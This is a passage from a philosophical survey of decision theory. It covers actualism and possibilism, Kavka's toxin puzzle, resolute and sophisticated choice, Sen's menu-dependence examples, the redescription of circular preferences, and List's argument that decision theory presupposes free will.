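Most of this debate is about moral obligation, and participants usually assume there is a definite fact about what the professor would do, not just a probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the same issues arise when what someone ought to do depends on her beliefs.

*Actualists* hold that an agent ought to choose the option with the best results, given what she would in fact do later, so the professor should decline. *Possibilists* hold that she ought to do whatever belongs to the best course she could follow over the rest of her life. On this view the professor should accept, because accepting is the first step of the plan worth 10.

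Both sides can agree that the professor is able to accept and write the review, but they dispute which kind of ability makes something an option. In a broad sense, someone can carry out a series of acts if she can take the first step, would then be able to take the next, and so on to the end. In a narrower sense, she can do something later only if she would do it, supposing she wanted to now. The professor may have only the broad ability, since he could sincerely want today to write the review and still not write it next month. Smith first adopted the broad sense but later gave it up, because people "could not make practical use" of advice to follow a course they would abandon.

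The main objection to actualism is that it lets people escape obligations by having a bad character. Baker adapts an example about Sarah, who is in the control room of a power plant during an emergency. If she holds down a lever briefly, she will save everyone. But the lever has a spider on it, and if she tried to hold it down, she would choose to let go and run, and everyone would die. If she sounds the alarm and leaves at once, half of them will survive. Actualists must say that she should sound the alarm. Yet she can hardly justify letting half of her colleagues die by pointing out that she would otherwise have chosen to let them all die.

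Possibilists don't excuse Sarah, but they have to recommend acts that will predictably lead to disaster. In Christopher Woodard's example, a woman would do best to buy a plane ticket and fly, but she is so nervous about flying that she would never board. Possibilists seem committed to saying that she ought to buy the ticket, even though she would waste her money. They usually reply that she ought to buy it and fly, but that *given* that she won't fly, she ought not to buy it. This keeps the theory consistent, but it leaves her with two answers when she has to decide whether to buy the ticket.

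A friend who knew the professor would surely tell him to decline. Possibilists can accept this, because they deny that the best advice to give is always true. Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. We should tell him to turn left if hundreds of lives depend on his turning right.

Baker thinks that both objections succeed because ordinary morality is inconsistent. People believe that a foreseeable temptation can give someone decisive moral reason to avoid it, and that decisive moral reason to do something justifies doing it. They also believe that nobody can justify a wrong by saying that she would otherwise have freely done something worse. These beliefs can't all be true in Sarah's case. Baker traces the conflict to an incoherent picture of agency, in which a person's future conduct is both something for her to predict and something she controls.

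Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they say both that the professor ought to decline and that he ought to accept and write, because each "ought" is relative to a different set of options. He ought to decline when the options are accepting and declining, and he ought to accept and write when the options are complete courses of action. He can't do both, but he can still do everything he ought to do. If he accepted and wrote the review, it would be true that he would write it if he accepted, so he would have had no obligation to decline.

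This makes obligations rather easy to acquire. Imagine a man who can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, and who would kill someone if he didn't gamble. Gambling is better than what he would do instead, so relative to that pair he ought to gamble, even though he could go to work. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), a blog post, dismisses disagreement over such cases as merely semantic, because everyone ranks the three options the same way. But a decision theorist can't dismiss it so quickly, because maximizing expected utility requires a set of options.

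Douglas Portmore's *securitism* takes as given only what the agent can't change now. A course of action is an option only if she could now have intentions and attitudes that would lead her to follow it. The attitudes must also be permissible. If a man could make sure of eating a healthy dinner only by irrationally believing that his life depended on it, then eating one is not among his present options.

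Securitists therefore need to know why the professor would fail to write the review. Suppose that if he accepted, he would do so insincerely, already intending not to write, but that a sincere resolution today would raise his chance of writing to 0.9. Accepting with that resolution is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so he ought to accept. If the resolution would leave his chance at 0.1, he ought to decline. Simple forms of actualism imply that he should decline in both cases, because they treat his insincerity as fixed, even though he could drop it immediately.

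Securitists still excuse anyone whose vices are stubborn enough to defeat her present intentions. Their advice can also change over time in a disturbing way. Jacob Ross describes Sally, a woman of excellent character whom kidnappers are going to corrupt. Whatever she intends today, she will kill at least one person in five years, so securitism implies that she ought to kill exactly one then. When the day comes, she will be able to refrain, and securitism will imply that she ought to kill no one. A securitist can reply that Sally has no more control today over her conduct in five years than over a stranger's, so she has to plan around it in the same way.

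### Chisholm's paradox

The professor's case also causes trouble for the logic of obligation. In standard deontic logic, someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. So if the professor ought to accept and write, he ought to accept. But it also seems that he ought not to accept, and the same logic does not allow both. Roderick Chisholm presented a paradox of this kind in 1963, using conditionals. Adapted to the review, it consists of four plausible statements:

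1. The professor ought to write the review.
2. It ought to be that if he writes it, he accepts.
3. If he believes that he won't write it, he ought not to accept.
4. He believes that he won't write it.

Statements 1 and 2 imply that he ought to accept, and statements 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to. Chisholm concluded that deontic logic had to change.

Hedden keeps the logic and rejects statements 1 and 2. In his view, the professor's only options are the decisions he can make now, and writing a review next month is not one of them. He can decide to decline, or decide to accept and leave the writing for later. If Bratman is right that people can't make decisions they believe they won't carry out, the professor can't decide to accept and write. Even if he could, that decision would be worth only 1, assuming it left his chance of writing at 0.1. So he ought to decide to decline, and there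 is no second set of options to produce a conflicting answer.

Hedden argues that the professor may still deserve criticism, though not for declining, so this need not be another excuse for procrastinators. If the professor really is weak-willed, he lacks an ability to control his future self, which may be a failure of rationality. If he has no good evidence that he would procrastinate, he is at fault for believing that he would. But if he has good evidence that happens to be misleading, and he did nothing irrational to bring it about, he deserves no criticism.

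### A million dollars for an intention

A more diligent professor would have no problem, but *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which diligence doesn't seem to help. A billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. If a reliable brain scanner detects the intention, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning, and she will be free to change her mind and not drink the toxin.

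Suppose that the money has a utility of 100 for her and the illness −1.

| Tomorrow afternoon | The million is in her account | It is not |
|---|---|---|
| She drinks the toxin | 99 | −1 |
| She does not drink it | 100 | 0 |

Whichever column she is in by then, she will be better off by 1 if she doesn't drink, and she can see this tonight.

Her first idea is to form the intention, collect the money and pour the toxin away. But someone who is planning to pour it away doesn't intend to drink it, and the scanner will show that. She then considers really drinking it, since a million dollars is worth a day of illness. But drinking it in the afternoon can't affect a payment that either arrived that morning or didn't. So she decides to intend tonight to drink it and to change her mind after midnight. Again, she can't intend to drink it while planning to change her mind, so at most, Kavka writes,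 she intends to intend to drink it.

The billionaire's contract rules out arrangements that would give her a reason to drink, such as making a promise to someone who would never release her from it, or agreeing to give everything she owns to her least favourite political party if she doesn't drink. It also rules out hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. She looks for evidence that only people who drank the toxin were ever paid, and finds none. As midnight approaches, she grits her teeth and tells herself over and over that she will drink it.

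Kavka's explanation is that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for the act, rather than orders one gives oneself. If they were orders, she could just give the order at midnight. The million dollars is a reason to *intend* to drink, but she has no reason to drink and a good reason not to. Kavka thinks that reasons for action constrain what people can intend, just as evidence constrains what they can believe.

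The puzzle matters for Hedden's view that options are decisions. Deciding to drink the toxin would earn the agent a million dollars, so it has far higher expected utility than anything else she might decide tonight. If that decision were one of her options, she would be irrational not to make it. Hedden can avoid this result by appealing to Bratman's limit, which implies that the agent can't decide to drink because she believes she would not carry out the decision.

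Bratman's explanation differs slightly from Kavka's, as an example Hedden takes from Anscombe shows. A prisoner on the way to interrogation decides not to give up her comrades, although she knows that she will crack under torture. She has excellent reasons to keep silent, so on Kavka's account nothing prevents her from intending to. On Bratman's, she can't decide to, because she believes that she will fail. Like the prisoner, the professor has good evidence that he won't do what he has good reason to do, which is write the review, whereas the woman with the toxin has no good reason to drink it.

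### Sophisticated and resolute choice

According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, most philosophers agree that an ordinary rational person could not form the intention to drink the toxin just by deciding to, and the most prominent dissenters are David Gauthier and Edward McClennen. Their position is part of a wider dispute about how to choose when one may not later carry out one's plan.

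A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she would do at each later stage, discards every plan she would not follow, and takes the best of the rest. A *resolute* chooser adopts the plan with the best results overall and then follows it, even when she would otherwise have preferred to do something else. The professor gets 5 if he is sophisticated, because he declines the review, and 10 if he is resolute, because he accepts and writes it. If he is naive, he also adopts the plan worth 10, but he has only a 0.1 chance of following it.

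A sophisticated professor could do better than 5 by committing himself in advance. Suppose that leaving a large deposit with a stern colleague would ensure he wrote the review, but the worry and embarrassment would leave him 2 worse off. He would end up with 8, and he would accept any loss smaller than 5. A resolute professor would write the review without the deposit and avoid the loss. McClennen used comparisons like this to argue that resolute choice is rational, since resolute people do better by their own standards.

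The disagreement is about how far an agent controls her later self. A sophisticated chooser treats that self much like another person. She can predict its choices and influence them by changing the incentives, but she can't make them in advance. A resolute chooser thinks she can settle now what she will do later, and that her later self has reason to respect that decision.

A sophisticated chooser offered the billionaire's deal sees that she would not drink, so she doesn't form the intention to drink and ends up with 0. A resolute chooser decides to drink, receives the million and drinks, which leaves her with 99. She can't get 100 by planning to give up her resolve after breakfast, because then she wouldn't have an intention to drink for the scanner to detect.

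McClennen and Gauthier each try to explain why drinking would be rational once the money is in the bank. McClennen argues that adopting a plan can shape what a person prefers when the time comes to act on it. Under Gauthier's test, carrying out a plan is rational if the agent can expect to do better by carrying it out than if she had never adopted it. Drinking passes this test because it leaves her with 99, whereas she would have had 0 without the plan. But someone whose threat fails to deter anyone will usually do worse by carrying it out than if she had never made it, so under this test she should drop it.

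Gauthier's test has a weakness, which is that by the afternoon she can no longer choose never to have adopted the plan and can choose only between 99 and 100. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that a rational intention does not make the act rational in the way Gauthier needs. Levy also rejects an argument that treats the intention as a promise to oneself. Kavka had allowed that such a promise might work, but only for the strange people who take pride in never releasing themselves from one.

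### What plans are for

*Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman 1998) starts from the reasons people plan. They have limited time and attention, so they can't work everything out afresh each moment. They also need to predict their own conduct to organize their lives and coordinate with others. Someone who reopened every question whenever she could would lose these benefits, so plans need some stability.

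He thinks agents abandon plans too readily under sophisticated choice and not readily enough under resolute choice. He proposes, roughly, that an agent should stick to her plan if, once it is over, she would be glad to have stuck to it and would regret having given it up. For example, a woman plans to have only one beer with dinner so that she can enjoy a book afterwards, but after the first beer she briefly prefers a second. She should refuse it, because by the end of the evening she would regret having drunk it. In the toxin case, the woman who has the million would be glad afterwards not to have made herself ill, so she has no such reason to drink.

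Bratman therefore agrees with Kavka about the toxin, but he gives plans more authority than a sophisticated chooser does. If the professor accepts, he should write the review when the time comes, because he would regret not writing it. But he may still fail to write it, so this doesn't show that he should accept today.

Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, explains differently why earlier decisions have authority. Ferrero groups McClennen with those who treat a decision as a device for managing a reluctant future self, and objects that such devices manipulate the agent when a decision ought to guide her. In Ferrero's view, a decision saves her from deliberating twice. It gives her a reason to act without reconsidering when the time comes, but only if she is entitled to believe that she would reach the same conclusion again. A decision to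 drink the toxin fails this condition, because she knows that she would decide not to drink it if she deliberated again.

Hedden's approach gives plans little such authority. He holds that the requirements of rationality apply to a person at a moment, and that sequences of acts are neither rational nor irrational. A decision theorist who agrees can still count the effects of making a plan, such as a better chance that the professor will write the review. But if the woman at dinner considers a second beer, her earlier decision against it has no weight of its own. She has to work out the answer again, though planning was supposed to make that unnecessary.

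The alternative is to treat plans as options, as Savage did when he included the toast in the choice about the egg. We then have to say which plans belong in the table. Like "ford the creek", "accept and write" is a bad entry because it takes success for granted. To rank adopting the plan, the reviewer needs a credence that he will write the review if he adopts it, and this depends on how much control today's decision gives him over what he does next month.

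## The last apple in the basket: how options and outcomes are described

"Accept and write" was a bad entry because it assumed too much. An entry can also leave out something the agent cares about, such as what other options are available. The economist Amartya Sen gives the standard example in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A dinner guest is offered a fruit basket with one apple left in it. She would like the apple, but she thinks it rude to take the last one, so she takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one.

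Her choices break a rule called contraction consistency. Under this rule, if someone would choose an option from a large set, she must also be willing to choose it from any smaller set that still contains it. If C(S) stands for the options she is willing to choose from a set S, the rule is:

If x is in C(T), and S is a part of T that contains x, then x is in C(S).

The guest's choices are:

C({nothing, apple 1, apple 2}) = {apple 1}

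C({nothing, apple 1}) = {nothing}

Anyone who maximizes a fixed utility obeys the rule, because an option with the highest utility in a set still has the highest utility when other options are removed. The guest's choice from the full basket requires apple 1 to have a higher utility than taking nothing, and her choice from the emptier basket requires the reverse. Yet she seems reasonable. Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing something about the chooser's aims, values or norms.

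Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, discuss this case alongside another of Sen's. A man would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but he would stay at home if the acquaintance offered him a choice of tea or cocaine. He chooses home from the larger menu but not from the smaller one, so he breaks the rule too. His case is easier to handle because he learns something about his host from the larger menu, and decision theory already allows for new information. Accepting tea could mean having it in a house where people take cocaine or in one where they don't, and the offer of cocaine makes him sure it is the first. The dinner guest, however, can see what is in the basket, and she learns nothing new about the first apple from the presence of the second.

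### Putting the menu into the outcome

The usual repair is to describe the guest's outcomes more fully. Suppose taking one of two apples has a utility of 8 for her, taking nothing 5, and taking the last apple 2. She then maximizes utility by taking an apple when there are two and taking nothing when there is only one.

Describing her option as "taking the last apple" changes what she is choosing. The option now includes what else was in the basket and that she was the one who took the apple, as well as the fruit itself and who eats it. Taking an apple from the full basket is then a different option from the one she declines, so contraction consistency no longer connects her two choices. If every description mentioned the whole menu, no option would ever appear on two menus, and nobody could violate contraction consistency.

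Bossert and Suzumura propose a solution that doesn't redescribe the outcomes. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option the norm forbids choosing from it. The guest's norm has one pair, which forbids taking the apple when the menu is {nothing, apple 1}. She picks the best option the norm permits, so a single ranking that puts apples above nothing accounts for both of her choices.

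They prove that, given a norm, some ranking of this kind fits a person's choices if and only if the choices pass a certain test. Say that she *reveals* x to be at least as good as y if she is willing to choose x from some menu where the norm permits y. The test is that if an option permitted on a menu is revealed to be at least as good as every option permitted there, she must be willing to choose it from that menu. The test can rule out choices only if the norm is fixed beforehand. Otherwise, someone could excuse any choices by inventing a norm that forbids every option that wasn't chosen.

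The two repairs explain the same behaviour by attributing different attitudes to the guest. If the menu is part of the outcome, she would rather have nothing than the last apple. On Bossert and Suzumura's approach, she may still prefer the apple but leave it because of the norm.

### Maurice's holiday

Redescription matters even more when someone's preferences run in a circle. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, discusses a traveller called Maurice. Sightseeing bores him, so he prefers staying at home to visiting Rome. Mountains frighten him, so he prefers Rome to mountaineering. But he also prefers mountaineering to staying at home. If H, R and M stand for home, Rome and mountaineering, and > means "is preferred to", his preferences are:

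H > R > M > H

This violates *transitivity*, the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. No utilities fit these preferences, because staying at home would need a higher utility than itself. The preferences also seem to expose Maurice to exploitation. If he has a ticket to Rome, he will swap it for staying at home, then swap that for a mountaineering trip. He will then pay a euro to swap the trip for a ticket to Rome, which leaves him where he started but one euro poorer.

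Maurice has an explanation, which is that staying at home would be cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering. It would not be cowardly if he could only have gone to Rome. In the formal version given by Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, staying at home therefore splits into two outcomes. H<sub>r</sub> is staying at home when the alternative is Rome, and H<sub>m</sub> is staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering. The circle becomes a line:

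H<sub>r</sub> > R > M > H<sub>m</sub>

Broome thinks transitivity is part of what "better" means, so a fully described option cannot gain or lose value just because someone compares it with something else. If the comparison affects how Maurice sees staying at home, the description of staying at home should include that effect. Otherwise, his preferences really are circular.

The new description also helps to predict what he would do if he had all three choices. Staying at home would presumably still be cowardly, since he could go mountaineering, so he would go to Rome. The original circle of preferences can't be used to predict his choice, because whichever of the three he considers, he prefers one of the others.

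### Whether redescription empties the theory

But anybody could make a circle of preferences disappear as Maurice did. Suppose that a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, for no reason at all. He can treat tea when the alternative is coffee as a different outcome from tea when the alternative is juice, and his circle disappears too. Thoma adds that if descriptions are fine enough, no outcome ever occurs twice, so nobody's behaviour could reveal circular preferences even if she had them. Transitivity would then be an empty requirement.

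Broome used this problem against a view that many decision theorists hold, which he called moderate Humeanism after David Hume. On this view, no preference is irrational by itself, apart from those that rest on false beliefs, but some combinations of preferences are. Broome argued that the combinations can't be irrational unless some single preferences are too. He suggested two ways to give transitivity some force:

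- Two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.
- Outcomes may differ as finely as anyone likes, but rationality requires indifference between them if nothing about the difference could justify a preference.

Under either rule, Maurice is rational if avoiding cowardice is a good enough reason to prefer H<sub>r</sub> to H<sub>m</sub>, and otherwise his preferences are still circular. The tea drinker has no reason to offer, so his preferences are circular in any case. But both rules make certain preferences irrational, however well they fit with a person's other preferences, and a Humean can't accept that. Broome concluded that a Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". An extreme Humean allows any pattern of preferences among things a person might actually have to choose between.

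Other philosophers have looked for a limit in the agent's own attitudes. According to Thoma, Philip Pettit would treat two outcomes as distinct if they differ in some quality the agent cares about, where caring is something other than having preferences among outcomes. Going to the cinema tonight might be fun and might disappoint one's mother, and these qualities move a person to go or to stay. Mamou objects that Pettit does not adequately support the further claim that decision theory must take its account of these qualities from everyday psychology.

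James Dreier would separate outcomes whenever the agent actually prefers one to the other in some circumstances, and James Joyce has an equivalent rule. Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares that staying at home means turning down the mountains. If Maurice had never noticed that his preferences form a circle, or had noticed and didn't care, he would be irrational. One test is whether he prefers staying at home with Rome as the alternative (H<sub>r</sub>) to mountaineering (M), as his new ranking implies. He can only imagine this choice, because if mountaineering were available, Rome would no longer be the only alternative to staying at home.

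Mamou invents a second traveller to show that people can fail this test and still be reasonable. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But if she went to Rome when she could have stayed in her own country, its old rivalry with Italy would make her homesick. Her trip to Rome therefore splits into two outcomes, depending on whether she could have stayed home. She fails the test because she always prefers the mountains to home. A third traveller, Alanis, is like Mauricette except that she would also prefer H<sub>r</sub> to M. She passes the test, but she cares about how Rome compares with home, so passing it does not explain why her circle is acceptable. Dreier could ask about every imaginary comparison, but Mamou doubts that people must consider them all before deciding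 how to describe a choice.

Mamou answers that decision theory assumes a description includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can't hold that both the three-outcome and the four-outcome description are complete. He is irrational if the first is complete, but not if the second is. Transitivity therefore applies once the description is settled, and choosing the description requires a separate theory. This protects the axiom but leaves Broome's question unanswered. Mamou admits that an argument against Humeanism might still succeed at the earlier stage of deciding which descriptions are acceptable.

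The choice of rule matters in an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to choose between policies for a disease that threatened 600 lives. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. But when the certain result was described as 400 people dying, most preferred the gamble, even though the policies were the same. On Broome's rule, these people are inconsistent, because it would be hard to justify a preference between "200 are saved" and "400 die". On a rule based on actual preferences, they are different outcomes for anyone who prefers the first, so that person may be consistent.

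Buchak (2009), reviewing José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality* under the same title, explains why no single rule seems to suit every use of the theory. To explain what people chose in the experiment, we have to treat the two descriptions as different, because the subjects responded to them differently, but to assess those choices we have to treat the descriptions as the same. Buchak also reports Bermúdez's objection that we can't apply Broome's rule until we know which preferences are rational, which is what the theory was supposed to help us find out. The objection seems strongest against anyone who hoped decision theory would be a complete account of rationality, which Broome argued it can't be.

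### Savage's impossible acts

Fine descriptions also cause a technical problem for Savage, whose proof requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes. Suppose a cloth covers the guest's basket, so she doesn't know whether it holds one apple or two.

| | One apple left | Two apples left |
|---|---|---|
| Take an apple | She takes the last apple | She takes one of two |
| Take nothing | She has nothing | She has nothing |
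| A function Savage needs | She takes the last apple | She takes the last apple |

The bottom row assigns the same outcome to every state, which makes it a *constant act*. Savage's theory requires a constant act for every outcome. But the guest can't take the last apple from a basket of two if she takes only one, so the bottom right cell is contradictory. Her constant act is therefore impossible by definition, whereas Thoma's example, an act that makes someone very happy even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow, is only extremely unlikely.

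Savage can't go back to the vaguer outcome "she takes an apple". One of his axioms, *state neutrality*, requires outcomes to keep their ranking whichever state they occur in, but taking an apple is better than taking nothing in one column and worse in the other. He needs this axiom because a person's bets reveal her credences only if the prize is worth the same to her in every state. Adding detail to the outcomes makes state neutrality more plausible, but it also makes more of the required functions nonsensical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an internal tension in the theory.

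The same thing happens with gambles. In a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, one of 100 tickets decides what a person wins:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 2 to gamble 1, but gamble 3 to gamble 4. Both gambles in each pair have the same outcome in the last column, and without that column gamble 1 is the same as gamble 3 and gamble 2 is the same as gamble 4. Under Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which requires people to ignore states where their options have the same outcome, these preferences conflict. Broome resolves the conflict by redescribing the $0 in gamble 1 as winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400, which is worse than ordinary bad luck. But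 Savage's theory would then also require a gamble that gives this outcome to someone who never had a certain $2,400 to turn down. Buchak's later theory avoids this problem by leaving the outcomes as they are and changing how they contribute to a gamble's value.

Dreier has argued that having to rank impossible acts is not such a serious problem. Perhaps people can compare them in imagination, as Maurice would have to do to pass Dreier's test. But nobody could observe these preferences in a person's choices, which is awkward for a theory meant to derive her beliefs from those choices.

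Jeffrey's theory, which doesn't need the impossible acts, can also explain Maurice's preferences. Suppose that staying at home without being a coward has a desirability of 10, Rome 6, mountaineering 4, and staying at home as a coward 0. The desirability of staying at home is an average of 10 and 0, weighted by his credence that it would be cowardly. When the alternative is Rome, this credence is 0, so home gets 10 and he prefers it to Rome. When the alternative is mountaineering, the credence is 1, so home gets 0 and he prefers mountaineering. Only his beliefs about his situation change, while his basic desires stay the same. As Mamou points out, however, Jeffrey's theory does not settle whether Maurice was entitled to treat cowardice as relevant. Dropping the impossible acts also has a drawback: even if someone's preferences satisfy all of Jeffrey's conditions, they may fit several sets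 of credences, which can differ on which of two things is more likely.

### The act of choosing

Sen returned to the subject in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), arguing that people can care about how a choice comes about and who makes it. In one of his examples, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host told her to sit in the most comfortable chair, but she won't rush over and claim it herself. The *culmination outcome*, which is who ends up in which chair, would be the same either way, but the *comprehensive outcome*, which includes the process of choosing, would differ. Sen thinks she may well be maximizing, provided she ranks comprehensive outcomes.

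Suppose a guest values being given the best chair by the host at 10, taking an ordinary chair at 6, and claiming the best chair at 3. If she has to choose for herself, she should take an ordinary chair. Jeffrey can record this easily because he defines an outcome as an act and a state together, so the outcome already includes her act of claiming the chair. Savage can record it too, but he then needs a function that assigns the outcome "the host gives her the best chair" to a state in which the host says nothing.

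The guest can't get the 10 just by choosing it, because it depends on her getting the best chair without picking it herself. She can only hang back and hope. This resembles the earlier case of closing one's eyes by accident, where the agent couldn't decide to do the thing with the highest utility. Including the process in the outcome therefore doesn't turn every outcome she values into an option.

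A description of the outcome may still not capture *why* the process matters to her. If claiming the chair is worth 7 less than receiving it, a sufficiently comfortable chair would make up for the rudeness. That may be true of chairs, but some people think that certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, are forbidden whatever the benefits. We could try to represent this by giving the avoidance of such acts priority over everything else. But many acts carry a tiny risk of killing someone, and their ranking would then depend on those risks alone, however small.

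According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Franz Dietrich and Christian List have proposed a framework that records more of the agent's reasons. In it, her preferences depend on the properties she perceives, which can be properties of the option itself, of the option in relation to its context, or of the context. For the dinner guest, these might be, respectively, that the apple is ripe, that it is the last one, and that she is in company. A theorist can then state which properties may count as reasons, whereas redescribing the outcome would show only that something made a difference.

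The act of choosing also matters, Sen argues, because people often have to choose before they have finished making up their minds. He illustrates this with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks. On the reading Sen finds more interesting, the donkey was unable to rank the haystacks, which is different from thinking them equally good. Neither haystack was then *optimal* (at least as good as every alternative), but both were *maximal* (no available alternative was better). Starving was not maximal, since either haystack was better, so the donkey should have eaten from one of them. Eating from one would not have shown that the donkey ranked it at least as high as the other, although anyone who equates preference with choice would have to say that it did.

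## A choice among three fruits: whether options must really be open

Economists who equate preference with choice start from a record of what someone takes from each menu. List (2024), in *Decision theory presupposes free will*, gives an example that includes these entries:

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| Apple, banana, coconut | Apple |
| Apple, banana | Apple |
| Banana, coconut | Banana |

Ranking the apple above the banana and the banana above the coconut explains these choices. We naturally read the top row as showing that the chooser could have taken any of the three fruits and took the apple. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature together made it certain that she would take the apple, so in one sense she could not have taken the banana. List, a philosopher, argues that if she really had no alternative, the table could not mean what economists think it means.

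List takes free will to require three things. The chooser must be an intentional agent, which means that she pursues goals in an intelligible way. She must have alternative courses of action to choose from. And her intentions must cause what she does, rather than some brain process that bypasses them. He argues here that decision theory presupposes the first two conditions, and he leaves the third to his other work. Some compatibilists would weaken the second condition, so that a person could be free without ever having been able to act differently. List instead requires that more than one option really be open at every choice.

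Decision trees contain such forks. Each path through a tree is a possible course of events. At any point in the tree, something is possible if it happens on at least one path that continues from there, and necessary if it happens on all of them. A theory of rational choice picks out one or more of these paths as rational. The chooser can take the coconut, although it would be irrational given her preferences. If the rational path were the only possible one, the theory would have nothing to pick out.

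Advice also presupposes alternatives. If the apple is the only fruit she can take, there is no point in telling her to take it. If the banana is the only one she can take, telling her to take the apple violates the principle that "ought" implies "can". An adviser could still try to work out which of the three apparent options was the real one, but that would be prediction rather than advice.

### If only the apple was possible

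List considers several ways to keep the table while denying that the other fruits were possible. One is to read the top row as listing the three fruits the chooser thought she could take, when in fact only the apple was possible. On this reading, economists who study revealed preference would need to know her beliefs before they could fill in the table. But an experimenter can see which fruits are set out but not what she believes about them, and these economists want to begin with observable behaviour and draw conclusions about the mind from it.

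On another reading, the experimenter is mistaken. This has a strange result when economists study people who are unaware of some of their options. Suppose a shopper hasn't noticed the coconut. If only the apple is possible, she is wrong to think she can take one other fruit, and the economist is wrong to think she can take two. Her view is then more accurate than the economist's, although we would normally say that the economist knows more about what she can take.

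A third proposal is that the banana is an option for Alice if someone else in her situation, such as Bob, would take it. But being in the same situation ordinarily means having the same options, which is what the proposal was meant to define. One could instead imagine a copy of the world with Bob in Alice's place, but nobody can observe such a copy, and the idea may not make sense. For example, if Alice is deciding whether to marry Bob, it is hard to imagine a world exactly like hers except that another woman has replaced her.

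These readings are as awkward as List says. But they all assume that if the banana was not open in his strong sense, anyone who thought she could take it was wrong. Alternatively, she could take it in the sense that it was within reach, nobody would have stopped her, and she would have taken it if she had preferred it. None of this is true of a mango that was never on the table. The experimenter can check most of it without knowing whether determinism is true.

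### From a useful assumption to a true one

List then argues that options really are open. Physicists believe in gravity and the Higgs boson, which nobody has seen directly, because their best explanations require them. He thinks that if the best explanations of human behaviour require open options, we should provisionally believe in those too. In his view, it would be inconsistent to accept unobservable things in physics and dismiss free choice as a useful fiction.

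But a theory can require something that doesn't exist. Savage's proof requires preferences over impossible acts, such as taking the last apple from a basket of two, and nobody concludes that people can perform them. List could fairly reply that Jeffrey's theory doesn't need these acts, while every version of decision theory has options. More seriously, the explanations may not require options to be open in his sense. The fruit table could be the same in a deterministic world and in one with some randomness in its physics, so the choices it records are not evidence against physical determinism.

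Kokko explains in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will* that List's wider theory allows physics to be deterministic and puts the open alternatives at the psychological level. A description of what a chooser believes and wants leaves out most of the detail of her brain, so it may be compatible with her taking either fruit even if a complete physical description is compatible with only one. Kokko objects that this does not answer an old worry that indeterminism is also incompatible with free will. If everything the chooser believes and wants is compatible with her taking either the apple or the banana, nothing she believes or wants explains why she took the apple.

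The economist Itzhak Gilboa agrees that people have to treat their options as open, but denies that the options are open. In *Free Will* (2008), he calls free will an illusion that is essential to rational decision making. In a passage that List quotes, he says that a rational person must consider what would happen if she chose differently, and must also learn from experience, including her experience of herself. Gilboa knows that he prefers coffee to tea, and not jumping out of the window to jumping. He concludes that "we often need to consider as possible worlds that we know are impossible", so to make a decision he has to set aside some of what he knows about himself.

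List replies that he doesn't drink alcohol, and anyone who knows him well can predict what he will order in a bar. He could still order wine, though it would be irrational given his preferences. A prediction based on someone's preferences implies only that the alternatives would make less sense for him, whereas predicting an eclipse from the laws of motion implies that nothing else can happen.

This seems to answer Gilboa's example, because knowing that you won't jump is different from knowing that you can't. But it also implies, oddly, that the wine is an open option for List because he might order it *against* his preferences, whereas one would expect it to be an option because he could have it if he wanted it.

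### Two weaker senses of "open"

That thought suggests a weaker definition, close to Schwarz's sense of "can", on which an option is open to someone if she would have taken it given suitably different beliefs and desires. Determinism doesn't rule out such options, because the chooser would have taken the banana if the past had been different in a way that made her prefer bananas.

The definition also keeps most of what List wanted to protect. Each row of the table lists fruits that she would have taken if she had wanted them, followed by the one she took. An option is possible if some beliefs and desires would lead her to it, and rational if it ranks highest given the ones she has. Advice also has a point, because it can change what she believes. If a friend tells her that the apple is rotten, she may take the banana.

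List (2022), in *Mechanical Choices*, finds conditional definitions of this sort too weak for free will. A common worry is that some people could not have had the other desires. A man who is terrified of bananas might eat one if he wanted to, but he may be unable to want to. This could matter a great deal for whether we blame him. It matters less for decision theory, which can keep the banana in his decision table and give it a very low utility. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn treats anxiety in much this way in *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, where he says it comes with utilities so negative that they "virtually dictate" what a person does to avoid it.

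Spohn holds that an act is uncaused from the agent's standpoint and caused from an observer's. If an observer drew the fruit choice as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, arrows would run from the chooser's beliefs and desires to her taking the apple, and from there to her enjoying it. The diagram she uses to decide has arrows out of the act but none into it, because she is comparing what would follow from taking each fruit, and the causes of her own choice don't help with that. Gaifman (1999), in *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, also keeps metaphysics out of the theory of choice by considering only the agent's perspective.

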